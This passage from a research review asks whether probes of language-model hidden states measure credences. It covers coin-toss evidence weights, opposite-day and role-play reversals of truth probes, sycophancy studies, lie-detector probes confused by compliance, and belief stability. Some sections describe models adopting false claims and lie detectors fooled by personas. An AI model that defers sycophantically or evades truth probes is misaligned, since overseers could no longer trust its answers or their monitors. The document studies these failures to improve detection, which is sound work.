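An ideal observer who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more has a = 64/82, or 0.78, and S = 16/82, or 0.195. The weight is 16 × 0.78/0.195, which is 64, the number of old tosses. If a model had a = 0.50 and S = 0.40, its weight would be 16 × 0.50/0.40, or 20, so it would be treating the 64 old tosses as if they were 20.

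For an observer who starts at 0.50 and sees 12 heads in 16 new tosses, the weight makes this difference:

| Weight of the old evidence | Prediction after the new tosses |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.61 |
| 64 (correct for 64 tosses) | 0.55 |
| 151 | 0.52 |

The experiment covered nine open models with between 8 and 397 billion parameters, answering without reasoning. Across these models, 64 tosses were worth between 20 and 53 as a record, and between 9 and 151 as a summary. The weight also depended on the question. An ideal observer should give the same answer whether asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability that the next toss is heads, apart from the factor of 100. The weights for five of the larger models were:

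| Model | Expected heads: record | Expected heads: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest, although their records and summaries had similar weights under the next-toss question.

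For a more direct comparison that needs no formula, the researchers picked records and summaries that gave estimates within 0.02 of each other and added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved by the same, correct amount in both cases, and only when the model was asked about the next toss.

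Layout also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B's prediction didn't respond to the new tosses at all when they continued the record's own line, but it did when they appeared on a new, labelled line. Several models' estimates moved about twice as far when the new tosses were given as a count instead of written out. None of these changes would affect an ideal observer's estimate.

Reasoning again removed most of the problem. Three of the Qwen models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw a summary or the record. If a model miscounted, its answer matched the wrong count. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the record.

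### Where the weight comes from

*Same Answer, Different Future* explains these results by proposing that the models don't store how much evidence lies behind a prediction, and instead work it out again from the text in the context each time they answer. This would explain why the wording of the evidence and the question matter so much.

Experiments on hidden states support the explanation. The researchers averaged the difference between hidden states after records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, then added that average to the hidden states at the end of a record. This changed the model's prediction as much as a real change in the record would have. In Llama-3.1-8B, sixteen new tosses then removed at least 88% of the added change, but 58% of a change that came from real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length left the added change in place, so the new evidence must have removed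 it. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly. The result did not hold in Qwen3.8-27B, which kept the added change about as well as one that came from real tosses.

Copying hidden states from a long record into a short one didn't transfer the long record's weight either. In Qwen3.8-27B, a record of 64 tosses counted as about 21 tosses, measured by the model's next-token predictions. The researchers copied the hidden states from the last four tokens of this record into a record of eight tosses. The short record still counted as only about 2 tosses, the same as in a control run.

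A probe usually reads the hidden state at one token. If the weight isn't stored there, a researcher can't tell how firmly the model holds the belief from even a perfectly calibrated reading of 0.80, and has to add evidence and measure how much the reading changes. The explanation may not extend to remembered facts, because a model that knows from training who directed *Fight Club* has nothing in the context to reread. The researchers tested only beliefs formed from the prompt or from changes to the hidden states.

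### Posteriors decoded from hidden states

Some researchers have decoded probabilities from hidden states and compared them with the correct ones, starting with small models trained on artificial sequences. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained models on symbols produced by processes that move between unseen states. An ideal observer of the symbols keeps a probability for each unseen state and updates it after every symbol. A linear map could recover these probabilities from the models' hidden states, although the models were trained only to predict the next symbol. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* found that the first attention layer performs a partial Bayesian update, because it has to process the sequence in parallel, and that later layers refine the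 result.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applied the method to more realistic text, generated by a "teacher" model that the researchers steered with a hidden variable with eight possible values. They trained a "student" model on this text, then fitted a linear map from the student's hidden states to an ideal observer's probabilities for the eight values. The decoded probabilities were a noisier version of the ideal observer's.

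But a control model that had seen the eight states just as often did nearly as well. The student's R², the share of variation that the map explains, was only about 0.08 higher. The paper attributes this difference to the student knowing how one state leads to the next. Once the text has stayed in one state for a while, the ideal observer is almost certain which state it is, so a model can nearly match the observer just by recognising the state. The tokens just after a change of state would be a better test, because there the observer has to combine a prior with weak evidence.

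*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full Bayesian test of hidden states. In each of five rounds, a user chooses one of three flights. The model has to infer the user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, and recommend a flight. One version of Gemma-2 9B learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, another learned from the user's true choices, and a third had no extra training.

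The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the ideal assistant's beliefs before and after the fourth and fifth rounds. At the best layers, they found:

| What the probe decoded | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the last round (KL divergence, 0 is perfect) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Belief after the last round (KL divergence) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
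| Size and direction of an update (correlation with the correct one) | 0.59 | 0.53 |

The version without extra training showed no such pattern. It serves as a control, because probes that could work out the beliefs by themselves would have succeeded there too. In both trained versions, the decoded beliefs didn't depend on the order of the rounds and responded appropriately when some of the user's choices were random.

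A correlation of 0.59 means that the decoded updates explain only about a third of the variation in the correct ones. More accurate decoded beliefs also didn't predict choices closer to the ideal assistant's. Inserting a particular prior into the hidden states of the Bayesian-trained version partly changed its recommendations, which is some evidence that the model used the beliefs. But Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted their probes to the correct beliefs with the evidence already in the prompt, so the probes could have learned features that merely accompany those beliefs. The results show that training can give a model something close to a decodable posterior, but they don't show that ordinary models have one.

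*Same Answer, Different Future* also cites work by Balcells and colleagues (2026) that decodes a large language model's beliefs as it continues a stream of evidence. This covers only one way a model can express a belief. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses strongly affected the probability of H as the next token (slope 0.74) but hardly affected the model's stated estimate (slope 0.02). When the prompt gave the probability of heads instead, the next-token slope was 0.01 and the model's estimate followed the given figure. A probe fitted to one kind of output may therefore miss evidence that affects the other.

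### Running the tests on a frozen probe

None of these experiments measured how much the output of a probe fitted without documents changes in response to evidence of known strength. A researcher could measure this with a fixed statement and a prompt that gives each source's accuracy on past questions, for example 60%, 75% or 90%. Compared with a neutral passage of the same length, a "yes" from a source with accuracy r should raise the probe's calibrated log odds by ln[r/(1−r)], which is 0.41, 1.10 or 2.20. If the probe measures a credence and the model accepts the stated accuracies, the slope of the measured changes against these predicted changes should be close to 1.

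A slope of 0.5 might mean that the model underreacts, but poor calibration or a document that rotates the truth direction could also produce it. Comparing shifts with each other is safer, because an error that multiplies every shift by the same factor cancels out. Whatever the slope, five independent reports should move the log odds about five times as far as five rewordings of one report, and reversing the order should make no difference. Starting from claims the model is unsure about helps keep five reports from pushing the reading to its limit.

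The test of evidence weight has the same advantage, because w depends on the ratio of two slopes. The researcher would give the model a record or a summary, then 16 new tosses, then the statement "The next toss of this coin will land heads", and fit the formula to the probe's readings. If the readings are all compressed by the same factor, both slopes shrink by that factor and w stays the same.

A truth-value probe trained on settled facts may not respond to statements about chance. Both slopes would then be near zero and w would be meaningless, so the researcher should first check that records with more heads give higher readings. If they do, the researcher should use the same prompts to measure the probability of H as the next token and the model's stated estimate. These two measures can have different weights, and comparing them with the probe's weight would show which one the probe matches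 more closely.

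## Telling a response to evidence from role-play and compliance

Telling a language model that today is opposite day gives it no evidence about astronomy, so its credence that the Sun is larger than the Earth should stay the same. If a probe's reading reverses anyway, a similar reversal after an article that contradicts the claim is weak evidence that the probe measures a credence. The article may have changed only the role the model is playing or the answer it is about to give.

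### Reversals in Gemma 3 27B

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They filled in each possible answer as though the model had given it and took the hidden state at "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression on these states learned to separate factual answers from non-factual ones.

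They summarised its output on a set of questions as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

φ is the probe's logit for an answer to question q. If "No" gets 2 and "Yes" gets −2 on the vacuum question, that question adds 4 to the margin. Raising every reading by the same amount doesn't change the margin. A weaker signal, or a rotation of less than 90 degrees, would shrink the margin without making it negative. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores the non-factual answers higher.

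The first probe was trained only on questions with no preceding conversation. Lampinen and colleagues then added a short conversation in which the user declared opposite day and the model answered two questions wrongly, claiming, for example, that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The probe's margin on new science questions shrank after the declaration and became negative after the wrong answers. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and Qwen3-14B gave similar but noisier results.

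Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, as the probes trained only on ally trials did in Jayabahu's game. They added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, still labelling each answer by the facts, and refitted the probe. The refitted probe could separate factual from non-factual answers whether or not the model was answering in opposites.

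Even this direction reversed in longer conversations. The researchers replayed two ready-made conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for generic facts stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

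| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakras result is more useful because people dispute the right answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). A conversation that Gemma itself produced had much the same effect as the replayed script. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and there was little change in the 4-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the latter makes less use of context.

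The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues pushed the hidden state just before the answer along a direction that normally made the model output "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it output "no" more often, though not after the consciousness conversation. A researcher who checks that a model uses the probed representation should therefore repeat the check with the document in place.

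### Role-play or updating?

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the representations adjust to the role the model is playing. Their best evidence is a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The readings swung back and forth as Gemma switched sides. The confidence of a reader weighing the arguments might also shift with each speech, but the shifts should get smaller as arguments accumulate on both sides.

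The rival explanation is that the model updates on what the conversation implies. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* defends a similar view of models that adopt a user's false claims. The paper tested four recent models on exam questions accompanied by a claim endorsing a wrong option, and varied the claim's source. Experts and reference works swayed the models more than users did, and sources with a higher stated accuracy had more influence. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answers mostly followed the source.

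Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, so trying to please the user is unlikely to explain much of the effect. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the response to corrections from reliable sources. These results show that a source's apparent reliability can affect whether a model adopts a claim, but they concern answers rather than decoded confidence.

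Several of Lampinen and colleagues' other results fit both explanations. A story about a civilization inside the Sun hardly changed the readings, and a story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them much less than the conversations did. That could be because the model was narrating instead of playing a part, or because fiction isn't evidence.

The same ambiguity affects their correction experiment. They added a final turn to the chakras conversation in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier claims. The margin moved substantially back towards the facts but didn't become positive. This shift is hard to interpret because a retraction is evidence against the retracted claims and also puts the model in the role of critic. The margin for generic facts unexpectedly shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

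The two explanations make different predictions about conversations that these experiments didn't include:

| Change to the conversation | If the reading follows the role | If the reading follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the claims and the model only listens | Much smaller shift | Similar shift, if the user seems equally well informed |
| The text says that the speaker is usually wrong, but the model still speaks the part | Similar shift | Smaller shift |
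| The first line says that the conversation is a play, but the model still speaks its part | Similar shift | Little or no shift |

The last change distinguishes a response to evidence from role-play and compliance better than a story does, because the model still plays the part while representing it as a pretence.

### Explicit personas

Experiments with personas come close to that test. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures and compared false statements each figure would have accepted with false statements on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

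The model took on the prompted identity in every test, but the decoded truth of the two kinds of statement stayed close. Falsehoods the character would have believed scored slightly higher, but remained outside the range of true statements. The probe could register larger changes. Fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice moved statements such as denials of historical atrocities 28% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Fine-tuning on examples of a historical persona moved that persona's false beliefs only 5% of the way.

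These results count against the simplest role-play explanation, that playing a part is enough to reverse decoded truth. The findings could be reconciled if readings follow a role mainly when nothing marks it as pretence. The chakras conversation drifted into its claims, whereas a prompt to be Darwin makes the pretence obvious. But the experiments also used different models, probes and topics, so the difference in results may have another cause.

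### Compliance with instructions

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes confuse truth with compliance. In one prompt, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer then appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it.

A truth probe trained on plain statements about cities and translations had an AUROC of 0.070 on this test in Llama 3.3 70B, so it nearly always scored the wrong but compliant answer higher. A version trained in chat format scored 0.105. All but one of the other published probes scored below 0.4. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked answers exactly backwards on a separate test, where the persona in the prompt privately held a false belief.

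This is a serious problem for the document test. If the prompt says "Answer from the article", an answer that agrees with the article is also the compliant one, so a probe that detects compliance would appear to respond to the article's evidence.

Better training data removed the confusion in these tests. von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly to the training data, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. The resulting probe scored 1.000 on the compliance test. They also placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, such as one telling the model to be a flat-earther, and the probe still scored 0.976. A researcher could train a probe this way and freeze it before adding any documents to the context.

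But Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training served the same purpose, and their probe still reversed in long conversations. von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges. Passing known controls also doesn't rule out untested confounders. In Gemma 4 31B, von Klinski and colleagues found that an earlier probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for confounders but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

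### Reading the coming answer

In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that probes for correctness, safety and bias mostly read the model's own distribution over answers. An answer's "basin" is the set of continuations that lead to it, and the basin's mass is their total probability. If a model answers the *Fight Club* question with "David Fincher" half the time and "It was Fincher" another 30% of the time, that answer's basin has a mass of 0.8.

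On this hypothesis, the hidden state before an answer reflects how concentrated the distribution is:

C = Σ m(a)²

where m(a) is the mass of answer a. With masses of 0.8 for Fincher and 0.2 for a rival, C is 0.68. If an article reverses the masses, C is still 0.68, so a probe that reads concentration would miss the change completely. The hidden state after a particular answer instead reflects that answer's mass relative to the others.

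Yu and colleagues tested this by training two kinds of probe, both with correct answers labelled as positive. They trained one kind on questions where the model favoured the correct answer, and the other on questions where it favoured a wrong one. On new questions, the first kind did better than a baseline that chose answers by their average token log probability, and the second did worse than the baseline. This happened in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

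They also trained probes only to rank pairs of *wrong* answers by mass. For Qwen2.5-7B, such a probe chose the correct answer to 78.0% of school science questions, compared with 50.0% for the baseline.

These results count against the claim that the probes read truth, but they count less against the claim that the probes read a credence. A model that answers sincerely will usually give the most probability to the answer it has most credence in. If it has more credence in a wrong answer, a probe for its credence should favour that answer too. The probability a model gives an answer can differ from its credence in that answer when it has another reason to give it, such as an instruction or a role.

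Yu and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't seem to hold for every truth direction. In von Klinski and colleagues' extra training questions, the model assigned the wrong answer more than 99% of the probability shared between the two options, yet a linear probe learned to score the correct answer higher. Lampinen and colleagues' refitted direction also kept working on opposite day, when the model gave mostly wrong answers. The hypothesis may still hold for the probes researchers usually train, because in ordinary training data the true answer is generally also the one the model would give.

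Answer mass also differs from answer persistence, which Tran proposed. If a model keeps an answer it has just given but would now prefer another, a probe for answer mass should give the kept answer a low score, whereas a probe for persistence should give it a high one.

### Stated beliefs that shift without much evidence

Models' stated views can also shift substantially as text accumulates. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models' stated positions before and after several activities. On moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its position 54.7% of the time after ten rounds of debate and 72.7% of the time after another model tried to persuade it with information. On political questions, Grok 4 changed its position 27.2% of the time after reading long texts and 10.8% of the time after doing its own research.

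Behaviour changed too, though not always to the same extent. When Geng and colleagues gave the models tasks in which each choice of tool implied a stance, GPT-5's choices shifted 40.6% of the time after a debate.

Geng and colleagues tested whether relevant information caused the shifts by masking the sentences most similar to each political topic. In this smaller experiment, Grok 4's rate of change after conservative texts was 90% with the full text, with the 200 most relevant sentences masked, and with only those 200 sentences. They conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information, but either part of the text was enough to produce the same rate. The remaining text might also have contained arguments for the same outlook. Since the questions are mostly about values, it is also hard to say how much a rational reader should have moved.

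In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used text with even less evidential value. Their method, P-StaT, changes which fictional or invented statements count as true and measures how many real facts the model then rejects. In one version, they placed 100 such statements before a question about a real fact. For instance, "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" has no bearing on whether Surat is in India.

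When the context contained invented places, the typical model nonetheless rejected about half of the city facts it had previously accepted. With places from fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, it rejected 27%. Some of these rejections may not mean that the model called the fact false, because P-StaT also counts the answer "neither true nor false" as a rejection. A list of invented places could easily make that answer seem more appropriate.

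A second version changed the probe instead of the prompt. Dies and colleagues relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained the probe on the new labels. The retrained probe rejected less than 2% of the city facts it had accepted before, and less than 8% in every domain they tested. The experiment can't show that the model's internal representation of truth stays stable while its output changes, although the result looks that way, because the hidden states came from statements with no context and only the probe's training labels had changed. The missing measurement is a frozen probe's reading with the 100 statements in the prompt.

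### Graded belief stability

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, take a different approach. They ask how well a model's belief survives alongside the other claims it doesn't reject. For a believed statement P, the score is:

γ(P) = share of non-rejected statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t

The researchers estimate Pr(P given x) by applying a probe to the sentence "Given x, P". The probe classifies such sentences as true, false or neither. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe assigns to any statement it classifies as believed. Across 12 models, the median score was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs.

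The score partly predicted behaviour. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs with similar probabilities and challenged the model three times on each. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain, but the differences were small, and the confidence interval excluded zero in the expected direction in only 11 of the 36.

This score is poorly suited to testing whether supporting evidence raises a credence. In the training data, "Given x, P" is labelled neither true nor false when x is false, so doubt about x lowers the probability of "true". Suppose a model's credence in P is 0.80 and would rise to 0.90 if x were true, but its credence in x is only 0.60. The probability that "Given x, P" is true is then 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, which is below 0.80 even though x supports P. Dividing by the total probability of "true" and "false" would give 0.90, and Dies and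 colleagues report a second estimator that normalises in this way.

They recognise that stability isn't always good, since a model that ignored all counter-evidence would be perfectly stable. They recommend varying how relevant, reliable and strong the new information is, to tell fragility from a proper response to evidence.

### Paired conditions

A researcher can do this with pairs of prompts that keep the claim the same but change whether there is reason to believe it. For a frozen probe that reads 0.80 for "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*", the pairs could be:

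| Contrast | Version that should lower a credence | Version that should leave it at 0.80 | What an equal fall in both would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A database that was right in 90% of past checks says that Fincher didn't direct the film | A database that was right in 50% of past checks says the same | The probe reads what the text asserts |
| Assertion | A film magazine prints the denial as a correction | A proofreading exercise prints the same sentence as an example | The probe responds to the words of the denial |
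| Framing | The denial appears in a passage labelled as an encyclopedia entry | The same passage carries the label of a novel | The probe reads what is true within the text |
| Instruction | The reliable database denies it, with no instruction | There is no denial, but the user asks for answers that assume Fincher didn't direct it | The probe may read compliance or the coming answer |

A source that is right half the time is uninformative only on yes-or-no questions. On a question with four options, an uninformative source is right 25% of the time. The quotation must also come from somewhere that gives no reason to believe it, since a newspaper quoting an expert would be real evidence.

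To isolate the effect of the instruction, the full design uses four prompts, covering every combination of with and without the denial and with and without the request. The request should make no difference to a credence, whether or not the denial is present. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares hidden states under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Using all three types here would help separate the effect of a particular instruction from the effect of having any instruction at all.

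Another pair of prompts would contain the same denial with the same stated source, but one would place it in the user's turn and the other in the model's own earlier turn. A much larger shift in decoded confidence when the denial is in the model's turn would suggest role-play.

Each shift should be measured against a neutral passage in the same frame. For the source contrast, the score is:

R = [s(denial, 90%) − s(neutral, 90%)] − [s(denial, 50%) − s(neutral, 50%)]

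where s is the calibrated log odds. For a credence that follows the stated accuracies, R should be −2.20. If the probe reads only what the text asserts, R should be about zero. The researcher should also include false statements that the source affirms, because a drift towards "false" would lower their readings when the evidence should raise them.

An equal response to both versions counts against a credence only if the model can tell them apart, which it may not be able to do. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises research in which models judged the reliability of sources little better than chance and relied about twice as much on popularity. It also describes work in which models preferred institutions to individuals until the less credible source repeated its claim. A useful precaution, described in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), is to use conflicting claims that are equally plausible, so that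 only the source differs.

Stating the source's reliability outright helps with some models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model's rate of deferring to a wrong suggestion rose from 1.3% to 58.6% as the source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%. A Qwen model's rate fell slightly, from 27.3% to 25.9%. A probe on the Qwen model might show no effect of reliability because the model had not used the stated figure. The researcher should therefore begin with models whose answers respond to stated reliability, and ask them in a separate run which source is more reliable and whether the passage is fiction.

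If a model passes these checks but, across many questions, the probe's reading falls as far for the 50% source as for the 90% source, or as far for the novel as for the encyclopedia, the reading isn't behaving as a credence. This would be the clearest evidence against calling it a credence, though a large fall after the instruction alone would also count against it.

A mixed result is also possible. Suppose the reliable denial lowers the log odds by 2.2, the unreliable one has no effect, and the instruction alone lowers them by 0.8. The probe would then be responding to evidence, but also to the instruction, which isn't evidence. The researcher could try to remove the instruction's effect by training a new probe on answers that conflict with instructions, then freezing it and running every pair again.
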